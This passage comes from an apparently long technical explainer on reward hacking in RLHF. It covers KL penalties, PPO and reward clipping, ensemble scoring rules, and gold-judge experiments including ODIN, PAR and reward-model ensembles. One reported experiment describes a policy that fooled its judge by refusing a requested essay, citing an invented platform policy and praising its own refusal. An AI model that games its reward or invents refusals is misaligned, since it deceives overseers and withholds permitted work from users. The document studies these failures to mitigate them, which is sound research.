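The advantage A measures how much better the answer scored than expected. If A is positive, PPO stops pushing the answer's probability up once ρ exceeds 1 + ε. But π_old is a recent version of the policy, not the fixed reference policy, and PPO replaces it after every batch. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, an exploit that became 1.2 times as frequent with each batch would go from 0.1% of answers to 85% in 37 batches. Ratio clipping therefore only slows the policy's movement towards an exploit. It can still help in a run of limited length, and *ODIN* found less reward hacking with a smaller ε.

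### A limit on the score

In the three-answer example, clipping scores at 2 lowers the exploit's score from 10 to 2 and leaves the ordinary answer at 0 and the good answer at 2. At β = 1, the exploit's weight falls from 22.03 to 0.001 × e² = 0.0074, and its share of the answers falls from 93% to 0.5%. The true reward rises from −4.59 to 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a scorer without errors.

That result depends on where the limit lies, and more so as the KL penalty gets weaker:

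| Limit | Exploit at β = 1 | True reward at β = 1 | Exploit at β = 0.1 | True reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | −4.59 | 100% | −5.00 |
| 5 | 8.3% | 0.41 | 100% | −5.00 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.83 | 99.6% | −4.97 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.87 | 1.0% | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.45 | 1.0% | 1.93 |

A limit of 3 looks nearly as good as a limit of 2 at β = 1, but it fails completely at β = 0.1, because the exploit still scores one point more than the good answer and the penalty is too weak to keep the policy from using it. A limit of 1 is safe but halves the gain at β = 1. To choose a good limit, a developer has to know roughly how high an honest answer can score, and black-box methods are supposed to work without that kind of knowledge about the scorer's errors.

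Under the fixed-answer test, clipping the reward at 2 or lower removes the exploit's lead over the good answer, so the two score the same. A KL penalty doesn't achieve this at any β. But the exploit still scores higher than the ordinary answer, so training still makes the exploit more common.

As with 0-or-1 rewards, a tie gives both answers the same multiplier at the exact optimum. The exploit therefore keeps its reference ratio to the good answer, 1 to 99, however weak the penalty and however long training runs. Here that is harmless, since the exploit starts out so rare. If the reference policy had produced the two equally often, they would have stayed equally common, and the true reward would have approached −1.5 as β fell. (Actual training can still shift the ratio, as it can with 0-or-1 rewards.)

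Clipping can only reduce the advantage of answers with unusually high scores, so it does nothing about an exploit that scores below the limit. This is the normal situation in RLVR, where the check already returns a number between 0 and 1. For example, the answer "No. 0 1 2 3 4" earned the highest available reward, but an honest answer containing five numbers would have earned the same.

Clipping also removes reward differences between honest answers at or above the limit. Suppose the prompt also had an excellent answer with a proxy reward and a true reward of 6. Without a limit, its multiplier at β = 1 is e⁴ (about 55) times that of the good answer. With a limit of 2, the multipliers are equal, so training can't favour the better answer. The effect is stronger in GRPO, which learns only from reward differences within a group of answers, so if all 16 reach the limit, the reward can't guide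 the update. *ODIN* reports this trade-off in practice. Some limits improved results, but a tight one (c = 1) hindered learning, and clipping worked only with careful tuning.

A bounded reward, such as the sigmoid reward PAR, avoids exact ties by levelling off gradually. In the example, a plain sigmoid turns the scores 2 and 10 into 0.88 and 0.99995. The exploit still scores higher, so a bounded reward fails the fixed-answer test, but the gap shrinks from 8 to 0.12. Whether that is small enough depends on β. At β = 0.1 the policy produces about one exploit for every 30 good answers, and at β = 0.01 it produces about 1,500 exploits for every good answer.

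### Rules for combining scorers

An ensemble can lower the exploit's score without a preset limit, provided that some of its members rate the exploit correctly. Besides the mean and the minimum (also called worst-case optimisation), a third common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance among the scores:

$$r_{\mathrm{var}}(y) = \bar r(y) - \lambda\, \hat\sigma^2(y)$$

Here r̄ is the mean of the scores, σ̂² is their variance, and λ sets how heavily the rule penalises disagreement. Coste and colleagues compared all three rules in experiments.

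Suppose a second scorer agrees with the first on the ordinary answer and the good answer. The table shows the results at β = 1 for two ratings the second scorer might give the exploit. The variance is the sample variance, which is 50 for scores of 10 and 0.

| Second scorer's rating of the exploit | Rule | Combined score of the exploit | Exploit's share | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mean | 5 | 8.3% | 0.41 |
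| 0 | Minimum | 0 | 0.06% | 0.89 |
| 0 | Mean − 0.5 × variance | −20 | almost 0% | 0.90 |
| 10 | Any of the three | 10 | 93.1% | −4.59 |

The exploit's mean score is still 5, against 2 for the good answer, so the mean fails the fixed-answer test. Halving β to 0.5 brings the exploit back to 78% of answers. If only one of J scorers overrates the exploit, its mean score is 10/J, which falls below 2 only with six or more scorers. With an error of 1,000, more than 500 scorers would be needed. Clipping each score at 2 *before* averaging solves this particular problem, because a scorer that overrates the exploit can then add at most 2/J to the mean. With two scorers, the exploit's mean score is then 1, and it makes up 0.2% of answers. Clipping after averaging only produces the tie described above.

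The minimum passes the test if at least one scorer rates the exploit below the good answer. But it is just as sensitive to a scorer that underrates good answers. If the second scorer gave every answer 0, the minimum would be 0 for all three, and the policy's true reward would stay at the reference policy's 0.19.

All of these rules require comparable scores, but the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't set a zero point for a reward model. Adding 5 to all of one model's scores doesn't change how the mean ranks answers, because every answer gains equally. But under the minimum, it can stop that model from ever supplying the lowest score, which effectively removes it from the ensemble. Differences in scale distort all three rules. Developers therefore have to calibrate the scores first, for instance by subtracting each model's average score and dividing by its standard deviation, both measured on a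 separate set of answers.

### One formula for the three rules

The three rules began as heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula. They treat the reward of an answer as uncertain, with a distribution p over possible values. For an ensemble, p simply gives each member's score equal probability. They then imagine an adversary who may replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q but pays a KL charge for doing so:

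$$\tilde r(y) = \min_Q \left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)\right\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

When β is very large, the adversary leaves p almost unchanged and the formula returns roughly the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score and the formula returns the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The β chosen for the policy's KL penalty then also fixes λ, although Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that using one β for both purposes is a simplification.

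In the example, the scores 10 and 0 at β = 1 give an effective score of 0.69, close to the minimum. The variance rule with the matching λ of 0.5 gives −20, far below either score. The approximation fails here because two scores at opposite extremes look nothing like a normal distribution. A score of −20 does no harm when the answer is an exploit, but the rule penalises a good answer in the same way if its scores differ widely. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a typical error of about 71% for five scorers.

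The derivation also shows that uncertainty alone doesn't justify caution. Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of RLHF leads to the same formula with the signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)], so uncertainty *raises* the effective score. The exploit then scores 9.31 and makes up 87% of the answers, compared with 8% when the scores are averaged. Pessimism is a separate choice, which makes sense if one expects the policy to exploit the scorers' mistakes.

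None of these versions removes a shared error. If both scorers give the exploit 10, the formula returns 10 for every β.

### How many independent scorers an ensemble is worth

Between one scorer being wrong and all of them being wrong lie the realistic cases, where errors are partly shared. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse these with a formula that statisticians have long used for surveys. Let J scorers have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The variance of their mean error adds up J variances and J(J − 1) covariances:

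$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left(J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}$$

Independent scorers would have a mean error with variance σ²/J. The ensemble is therefore as accurate as a smaller number of independent scorers:

$$J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between scorers, five scorers are worth 1.67 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. The effective number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however many scorers are added. Lowering the correlation helps far more than adding scorers. At ρ = 0.1, five scorers are worth 3.6. Correlations in practice seem to be high. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit by Kohli (2026) in which nine judge models from seven families amounted to about two independent votes.

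If the errors really are independent, averaging works in the limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves this for the policy as well as for the score. Let π_v be the best policy under the true reward v, and π_J the best policy under the average of J scorers, both with the same β. If the scorers are independent draws, have bounded scores and are correct on average for every answer, then the expected gap in true reward satisfies

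$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_v}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_J}[v]\big| \;\le\; \frac{W}{\beta}\,\mathrm{sd}(v)\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{J}}$$

Here sd(v) is the standard deviation of the true reward and σ is the typical error of a single scorer, both measured on the reference policy's answers. W is the largest factor by which any of the policies involved can multiply an answer's probability. The proof first shows that a small error in the score causes only a limited loss of true reward, then uses the fact that the average of independent errors shrinks with the square root of J.

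The guarantee is loose when the KL penalty is weak or some answers are rare. In the three-answer example, W can be as large as 1,000 because the reference policy produces the exploit once in a thousand answers. Suppose each scorer misjudges the exploit by 15 points, as the original scorer does, but half err upwards and half downwards. Guaranteeing a true reward within 0.1 of the ideal at β = 1 would then take nearly nine million scorers. This is a worst-case figure, and a real ensemble could need far fewer.

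The scorers must also be correct on average, which is harder to achieve. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons tend to share the raters' biases, so averaging more of them makes the policy converge on the one that is best under the biased reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* leaves such systematic bias to future work.

The same paper describes a gap in the data that can produce large errors even when the raters make no mistakes. If raters compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals, a reward model can add any constant to the score of every refusal and fit the comparisons equally well. Reinforcement learning does compare helpful answers with refusals, so the constant determines which the policy learns to produce. An ensemble exposes the problem only if its members happen to learn different constants.

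### Why agreement doesn't rule out error

Disagreement between scorers is an attractive warning sign, because a developer can measure it without knowing the true reward. To see what it measures, split each scorer's error into a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. If the scorers have no fixed differences in calibration, the variance of the ensemble's error and the average disagreement D (the mean squared distance of the scores from their average) are

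$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The shared error appears only in the first expression, because it moves all the scores together and leaves the distances between them unchanged. If four scorers have a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.1, their average disagreement is 0.075 and the variance of their mean error is 1.03. Four scorers with no shared error and an individual error variance of 1 disagree ten times as much, but the variance of their mean error is only 0.25. A developer who trusted the ensemble with less disagreement would therefore choose the less accurate one. Discarding answers on which the scorers disagree has a similar flaw, since it removes errors that averaging would have reduced anyway and keeps the shared ones.

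Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the scores alone can distinguish a good answer from one that every scorer overrates. Adding any amount h(y) to the true quality of each answer y, and subtracting the same amount from every scorer's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. When both scorers give an answer 10, it may be an excellent answer that they rate correctly, or an exploit worth −5 that both overrate by 15. The argument has the same form as the label-swapping proof of Moya and colleagues, and to get around it the developer again needs either outside information, such as human ratings or a reliable check, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

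If a developer estimates quality with a stronger judge and subtracts the judge's score from each scorer's, the judge's mistakes enter every difference equally and look exactly like error the scorers share. In a simulation where the true error variance was 0.625, using one noisy judge gave an estimate of 1.63, while using two judges with independent mistakes gave 0.62. It is hard to know whether two real judges' mistakes are independent.

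### Shared error under search

A small shared error matters more when a policy searches for it. Afrin and Shihab study the simplest kind of search, which samples K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. They assume that the ensemble's error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The expected amount by which the ensemble overrates the chosen answer is then at most

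$$b + s\sqrt{2\log K}$$

The offset b adds the same error to every answer to the prompt, so it can't affect which answer is chosen. On average, the true quality of the chosen answer is at most 2s√(2 log K) below that of the best of the K answers.

The bound grows with the square root of log K, so going from 10 samples to 1,000 raises it by a factor of only 1.7. But adding scorers with correlated errors also lowers s slowly. At ρ = 0.5, an unlimited number of scorers only halves s², while going from 10 samples to 100 doubles log K. The bound is therefore the same for an infinite ensemble with 100 samples as for a single scorer with 10.

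The assumption about tails excludes the heavy-tailed errors discussed in the previous section, and it can be demanding even when errors have a limit. In the three-answer example, the error is 15 on one answer in a thousand and 0 otherwise. A set of 1,000 samples contains an exploit 63% of the time, so the average overstatement is 9.5. The variance of the error is only 0.22, and using that in the bound would give an overstatement of at most 1.8. A normal distribution whose tails cover this error needs a variance of about 16, which raises the bound to 15. Measuring the variance of an ensemble's errors is therefore not enough to rule out a rare exploit.

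The bound also holds for searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given everything the search has already found. Reinforcement learning can easily break this condition, because each update moves the policy towards answers that scored well, including those the ensemble overrates.

### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab measured how correlated real scorers are by testing five open reward models from three families, using a sixth, from the Llama family, to estimate true quality. Four of the models together had an effective size of about 1.5. When selecting the best of 32 answers, using four reward models instead of one reduced the average overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one answer-writing model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The shortfall from the best available answer shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The true effective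 size could be higher than 1.5 because the sixth model's own errors count as shared error.

A second audit avoided that problem by using mathematics problems with known answers. It compared all 31 possible ensembles of the five reward models on the same sets of 32 answers. Selecting by the mean of all five gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the test problems, while about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The minimum and the variance-based rule both reached 10.8%, but with 120 test problems this difference is too small to distinguish them from the mean. The generator was a very small model that solved 3% of the problems per attempt, so these results may not apply to stronger ones.

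Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that a developer could in principle compute from data. On the mathematics problems, it was too loose to be useful in any of the 855 settings they tried. They estimated it from 80 pairs of answers, and calculated that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000.

The two stronger judges were reward models from different families, both kept out of the ensembles. They ranked answers to the mathematics problems fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.42. The most troubling result is that the correlation was −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no automatic check exists and developers depend most on such judges.

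## Experiments with a stronger judge: KL penalties and clipping

In theory, a KL penalty or a limit on the score can help, but how much depends on which errors a real scorer makes and how early in training the policy learns to exploit them. Measuring this directly would require people to rate answers from many policies at many points in training, which is expensive, so most experiments use a stronger model as the judge instead.

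### The gold-judge design

In these experiments, researchers treat the scores of a relatively capable model, the *gold judge*, as the true reward. The gold judge labels pairs of answers, and a weaker scorer learns from those labels, as a reward model would learn from human choices. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy against the weaker scorer alone. The researchers record both scores throughout training to see when overoptimisation begins.

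*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* established the experimental setup that later work follows. A team at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, usually for 90,000 comparisons. The policy was a GPT-3 model, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs.

One riddle from the experiments, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how a weak scorer goes wrong. The researchers looked at which of the policy's many answers a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest. Among the first ten, it was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole. The gold judge also makes mistakes, since it scored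 the pothole at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

The design can't detect an exploit that both the proxy and the gold judge score too highly, because it looks like an improvement. The OpenAI team calls this the main limitation of its work, since the labels in real RLHF can differ from what people want. Its gold judge also labelled every pair consistently, while human raters often disagree. The gold judge and the proxies were all GPT-3 models, so they may share errors. The experiments therefore probably understate reward hacking.

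### How the gold score rises and falls

The OpenAI team optimised against the proxies in two ways, with PPO and with *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For best-of-n the KL divergence from the starting policy has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score R well:

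$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The starting policy has a gold score of 0. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model (b is unrelated to the KL penalty's β). Roughly, a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly errors reduce it.

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve gives a gold score of 1 at a KL divergence of 1 nat. The score peaks at 1.36 at 7.4 nats and falls to 0.19 by 49 nats. Beyond about 55 nats, the policy is worse than the initial policy. For any positive a and b, the reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, and the best-of-n curve does so at exactly four times. The proxy reward keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who sees only the proxy reward can't tell that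 the gold score has peaked.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold at the very start of training.

Larger reward models did change the curve in reinforcement learning, making its peak later and higher. The coefficient a could be held constant across reward-model sizes, while b shrank as the models grew. More comparisons also helped, but only once there were about 2,000, and training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

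The formula also predicts a benefit from stopping to collect new labels. If a developer splits the same distance d into k rounds and trains a fresh reward model for each, the gold score should rise by b·d·log k. With the invented values, two rounds would raise the score at the single-round peak from 1.36 to 2.30. This is an extrapolation rather than an experimental result, and it assumes a and b stay the same in every round.

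### A KL penalty that worked like early stopping

None of those runs used a KL penalty. In a separate set of runs, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, the OpenAI team varied the penalty coefficient. With a larger coefficient, the policy settled at a smaller KL divergence from its starting point, but the gold score at a given divergence did not change. Stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence would therefore have given the same gold score.

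The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. Theory predicts this, because the closed-form optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the reference policy. But the gold score didn't rise with it. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two scores, the researchers left it out of their other experiments.

The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from its starting point. This limit seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit KL penalty, but the researchers don't know why.

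A second caution is that plots of gold score against KL divergence are informative for runs that use the same algorithm, as the penalty experiment did, but not for comparing different algorithms. Reinforcement learning reached a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score.

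A KL penalty can be convenient even if it is equivalent to early stopping, because the run settles without anyone having to decide when to end it. But the developer has to choose β, and without a gold judge they cannot tell which β puts the policy near the peak.

### The same design with language-model judges

The models in the OpenAI experiments are old, and many developers now use language models as judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that reasons at length before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. They then used GRPO to train three policies, including Llama-3.1-8B, against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

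Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, without reasoning. Training raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers from 42 to 88, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Yet every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge was hacking severely by the end. Most of them earned the top score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, much as they had with larger reward models in 2022. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a scoring guide for each prompt, written by the gold judge, raised its agreement to 90 but didn't prevent the hacking.

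Liu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their standard runs because it didn't improve performance. When they added it to training against the non-reasoning judges, the policies still hacked the reward. A large enough β would always stop the hacking by keeping the policy where it started, so the finding covers only the strengths they tried. Still, it is consistent with the OpenAI result, and it comes from newer models and a different training algorithm.

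Training against reasoning judges initially seemed to solve the problem. With judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, citing an invented platform policy against writing essays. It then wrote out the policy and added a note praising its refusal. The gold judge gave this answer a 9. All 100 answers that the researchers inspected used this strategy. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against it, but this did not work.

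The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. When GPT-4.1 compared answers on the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, the same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

The gold score rose while the answers became useless, which is an extreme case of the gold-judge design's blind spot. The smaller judge's training may have contributed, because it had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's reasoning, the policies exploited only the smaller judge and the gold score fell as usual. A judge that copies another's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so that an exploit of one works on both. The KL experiments used only non-reasoning judges, so they don't show whether a penalty would have kept the policy from learning this strategy.

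### Clipping, KL and answer length

*ODIN*, the study of needlessly long answers, used GPT-4 as its judge instead of a gold judge of the kind described above. The researchers trained Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, against a reward model that had learned from human comparisons. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers to 300 prompts with those of the starting model. Since GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, the researchers plotted its verdicts against average length and looked for the settings that gave the best verdict at a given length.

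They searched a grid of settings for PPO:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0000005, 0.000001, 0.000002 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Limit on the reward, c | 2, 4, none |
| Limit on each PPO update, ε | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Answers sampled between updates of the sampling policy | 32, 64, 256 |

The full grid has 324 combinations, although some runs with the smallest β were not finished. Without reward clipping, a larger β kept answers from growing too long, but it also kept the policy close to its starting point and lowered the judge's verdicts. With reward clipping, β made little difference. Among answers about as long as the starting model's, the best reward limits gave better verdicts than no limit. In runs with ReMax, a simpler algorithm, a tight limit of c = 1 hindered learning, but a looser limit helped.

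The settings also affected one another's results. A smaller ε improved the verdicts by about 2.5 points without reward clipping, but once the researchers added reward clipping, ε values of 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2. Since tuning yielded no simple rule, the researchers changed the reward model instead.

Their new reward model has two outputs, or heads, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The sum of the two has to predict the human comparisons, while extra terms in the loss push the heads apart:

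$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{comparisons}}(r_Q + r_L) \;+\; |\rho(r_Q, \ell)| \;-\; \rho(r_L, \ell) \;+\; |W_Q W_L^{\top}|$$

Here ℓ is the length of the answer and ρ is a correlation. The second and third terms train the quality head's output to be uncorrelated with length and the length head's output to rise with it. The last term keeps the weights of the two heads, W_Q and W_L, from overlapping. After training, the researchers discard the length head and use only r_Q as the reward.

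The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on new human comparisons dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. For answers of at least 210 tokens, policies trained with the quality head received better verdicts at the same length than the best of the tuned PPO and ReMax runs. Eight students who rated answers from selected models also preferred those from the quality-head policies. Some length bias remained. When people had preferred the shorter answer, the new model agreed with them 45% of the time, up from 39% but still below the 50% expected by chance.

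The two-headed model is a targeted mitigation, because its designers had to know that length was the exploit. It changes which answers score highest, which no setting of β can do.

### PAR, a reward with a ceiling

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested limits on the reward more systematically. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and used a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge how often its answers beat those of the starting policy. Without a limit, this win rate collapsed once the proxy reward passed about 6. One hacked answer to a request for slides about aerospace chips begins "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads".

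A fixed ceiling on the proxy reward reduced the damage, and lower ceilings reduced it more. So did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, which increased the win rate and lowered the proxy reward. Fu and colleagues then replaced the hard ceiling with a sigmoid, a method they call PAR, for "Preference As Reward":

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

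The reference policy generates M answers to the same prompt, and PAR compares the new answer's score with the score of each. Each comparison uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer. This probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal, 0.88 if the new answer scores 2 points higher, and 0.998 if it scores 6 points higher.

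Subtracting the reference scores (*centring*) is essential because a reward model's scores have no natural zero point. Without it, training may start on a flat part of the sigmoid, where better answers get almost no extra reward. In the experiments, a plain sigmoid did much worse than PAR with a single reference answer, and one reference answer worked about as well as ten. A steeper curve, shifted so that it rose late, also did badly. It had a lower win rate at first and led to reward hacking later.

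The sigmoid makes PAR act like a KL penalty that gets stronger as the score rises. Near a centred score of 0, one more point from the reward model adds about 0.25 to the PAR reward. At 3 it adds about 0.045, and at 6 about 0.0025. Fu and colleagues list a KL coefficient of 0.005 among their settings. With that coefficient, the policy faces the same trade-off at 0, 3 and 6 as it would if it were trained on the original scores with coefficients of 0.02, 0.11 and 2 respectively.

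After one pass through the training prompts, the researchers tested each policy on a public benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, again with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. These win rates are adjusted for answer length:

| Method | Win rate against the starting policy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 899 |
| PPO without a limit | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipping to the running mean ± one standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,096 |
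| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Two-headed reward model from *ODIN* | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The clipping in this table failed completely, although a fixed ceiling had helped. This is probably because the clipping limits follow the average score, so they rise as the policy learns to exploit the reward model. Rescaling worked for one pass, but its win rate fell during a second pass, while PAR's stayed high.

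The zero for the two-headed model is hard to reconcile with *ODIN*, since a model designed to ignore length produced the longest answers in the table. Differences in how the methods were compared explain some of the discrepancy. In *ODIN* the researchers looked for the best results among many settings and several checkpoints, while Fu and colleagues took the final checkpoint of one configuration. They had also tuned their hyperparameters so that the proxy reward would keep growing, which makes reward hacking more likely. Under those conditions, a method that maintains its quality through long training scores better than one that reached a similar quality earlier and then lost it.

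Fu and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for PAR. They first argue that bounded rewards make training more stable, because PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards are hard to predict. They then present a theorem that, among all increasing functions with values between 0 and 1, the sigmoid gives updates with the lowest variance. The theorem can't be right as stated, because the sigmoid multiplied by one half is also such a function and its updates have a quarter of the variance.

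PAR's benefit varied across further models and algorithms. With an actor–critic algorithm that doesn't limit the size of its updates, Gemma2-2B ended at a win rate of 40% without PAR and about 74% with it. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which already rescales rewards within each group. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68% to 52% without PAR and finished at about 62% with it, so PAR reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it. DPO reached about 74%. Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO scored 84% without PAR and 81% with it, a difference well within the noise for a test set of at most 256 prompts.

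### Does a stronger KL penalty help?

Fu and colleagues found a higher win rate with a stronger KL penalty when they compared runs after the same amount of training. The OpenAI team found no gain, but they compared runs at the same KL divergence.

The invented curve from earlier, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, shows how both results can be true. Suppose two runs follow this curve for the same number of steps. The run with a weak penalty reaches 49 nats and a gold score of 0.19, while the run with a strong penalty reaches 9 nats and a gold score of 1.35. The strongly penalised run has a much higher score at the end of training, but the weakly penalised run also scored 1.35 when it passed through 9 nats.

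The same explanation fits *ODIN*, where a larger β made the verdicts worse. Strengthening the penalty gives up some improvement if the run would otherwise have ended before the peak, and prevents some damage if it would have ended far beyond it. Fu and colleagues similarly say that PAR helps by delaying reward hacking, which leaves a wider window for early stopping.

The published results don't prove this explanation, because Fu and colleagues plot win rates against the amount of training, and checking the explanation would require the KL divergence at each checkpoint. A stronger penalty may also have helped by stabilising the critic, which would be a real improvement in training rather than the equivalent of stopping earlier. The OpenAI team's warning about hyperparameters is consistent with this possibility.

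PAR's lead over the run with a KL coefficient of 0.1 is better evidence that a bounded reward does more than stop training early, because PAR had the higher win rate at a similar proxy reward. But the two runs may have had different KL divergences. In the OpenAI experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without improving the answers, so two runs with the same proxy reward could be at different points on the same curve of answer quality against divergence.

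## Experiments with ensembles

In the OpenAI experiments, a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. An ensemble changes the reward itself, so it might do better. The two main studies, both from late 2023, found that ensembles help, but their conclusions differ on whether an ensemble can stop overoptimisation altogether.

### Five scorers against a gold judge

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-judge design with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold judge, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. Because human raters often disagree, the researchers also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped.

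Each ensemble normally had five reward models, all trained on the same data with the same settings. The models differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

The first test was best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Ensembles of the 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Overoptimisation did not occur with the minimum or the variance rule, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy.

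Under PPO without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with β = 0.01, prevented it without notably lowering the gold score, and a longer run of 10,000 steps remained stable. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a β of 0.2, twenty times as large, and the policy improved much less. A weak KL penalty may be enough once the ensemble has removed some of the errors the policy would otherwise exploit.

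Coste and colleagues used the final gold score to choose the β for each method in their main PPO comparison. Developers normally have no gold score to guide them, and the best β wasn't always 0.01. For the ensemble mean with noisy labels, it was 0.1.

The advantage of ensembles looks smaller when answers are compared prompt by prompt. After PPO with noisy labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the variance rule beat the single-model policies on 63% of prompts. With 7-million-parameter reward models, it won on 59% of prompts, while the policy trained with the mean won on 51%, which is no better than chance.

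Adding a fourth reward model to the ensemble brought a noticeable gain, but adding a fifth usually helped little. The formula for effective ensemble size predicts these diminishing returns when the models' errors are correlated.

The researchers also tracked how much the members disagreed during PPO. When the policy maximised the mean, the variance of their scores grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Under the variance rule with noisy labels, it grew by only about 20%. The policy trained on the mean apparently found answers that some members overrated and others didn't, a kind of exploit that an ensemble can catch.

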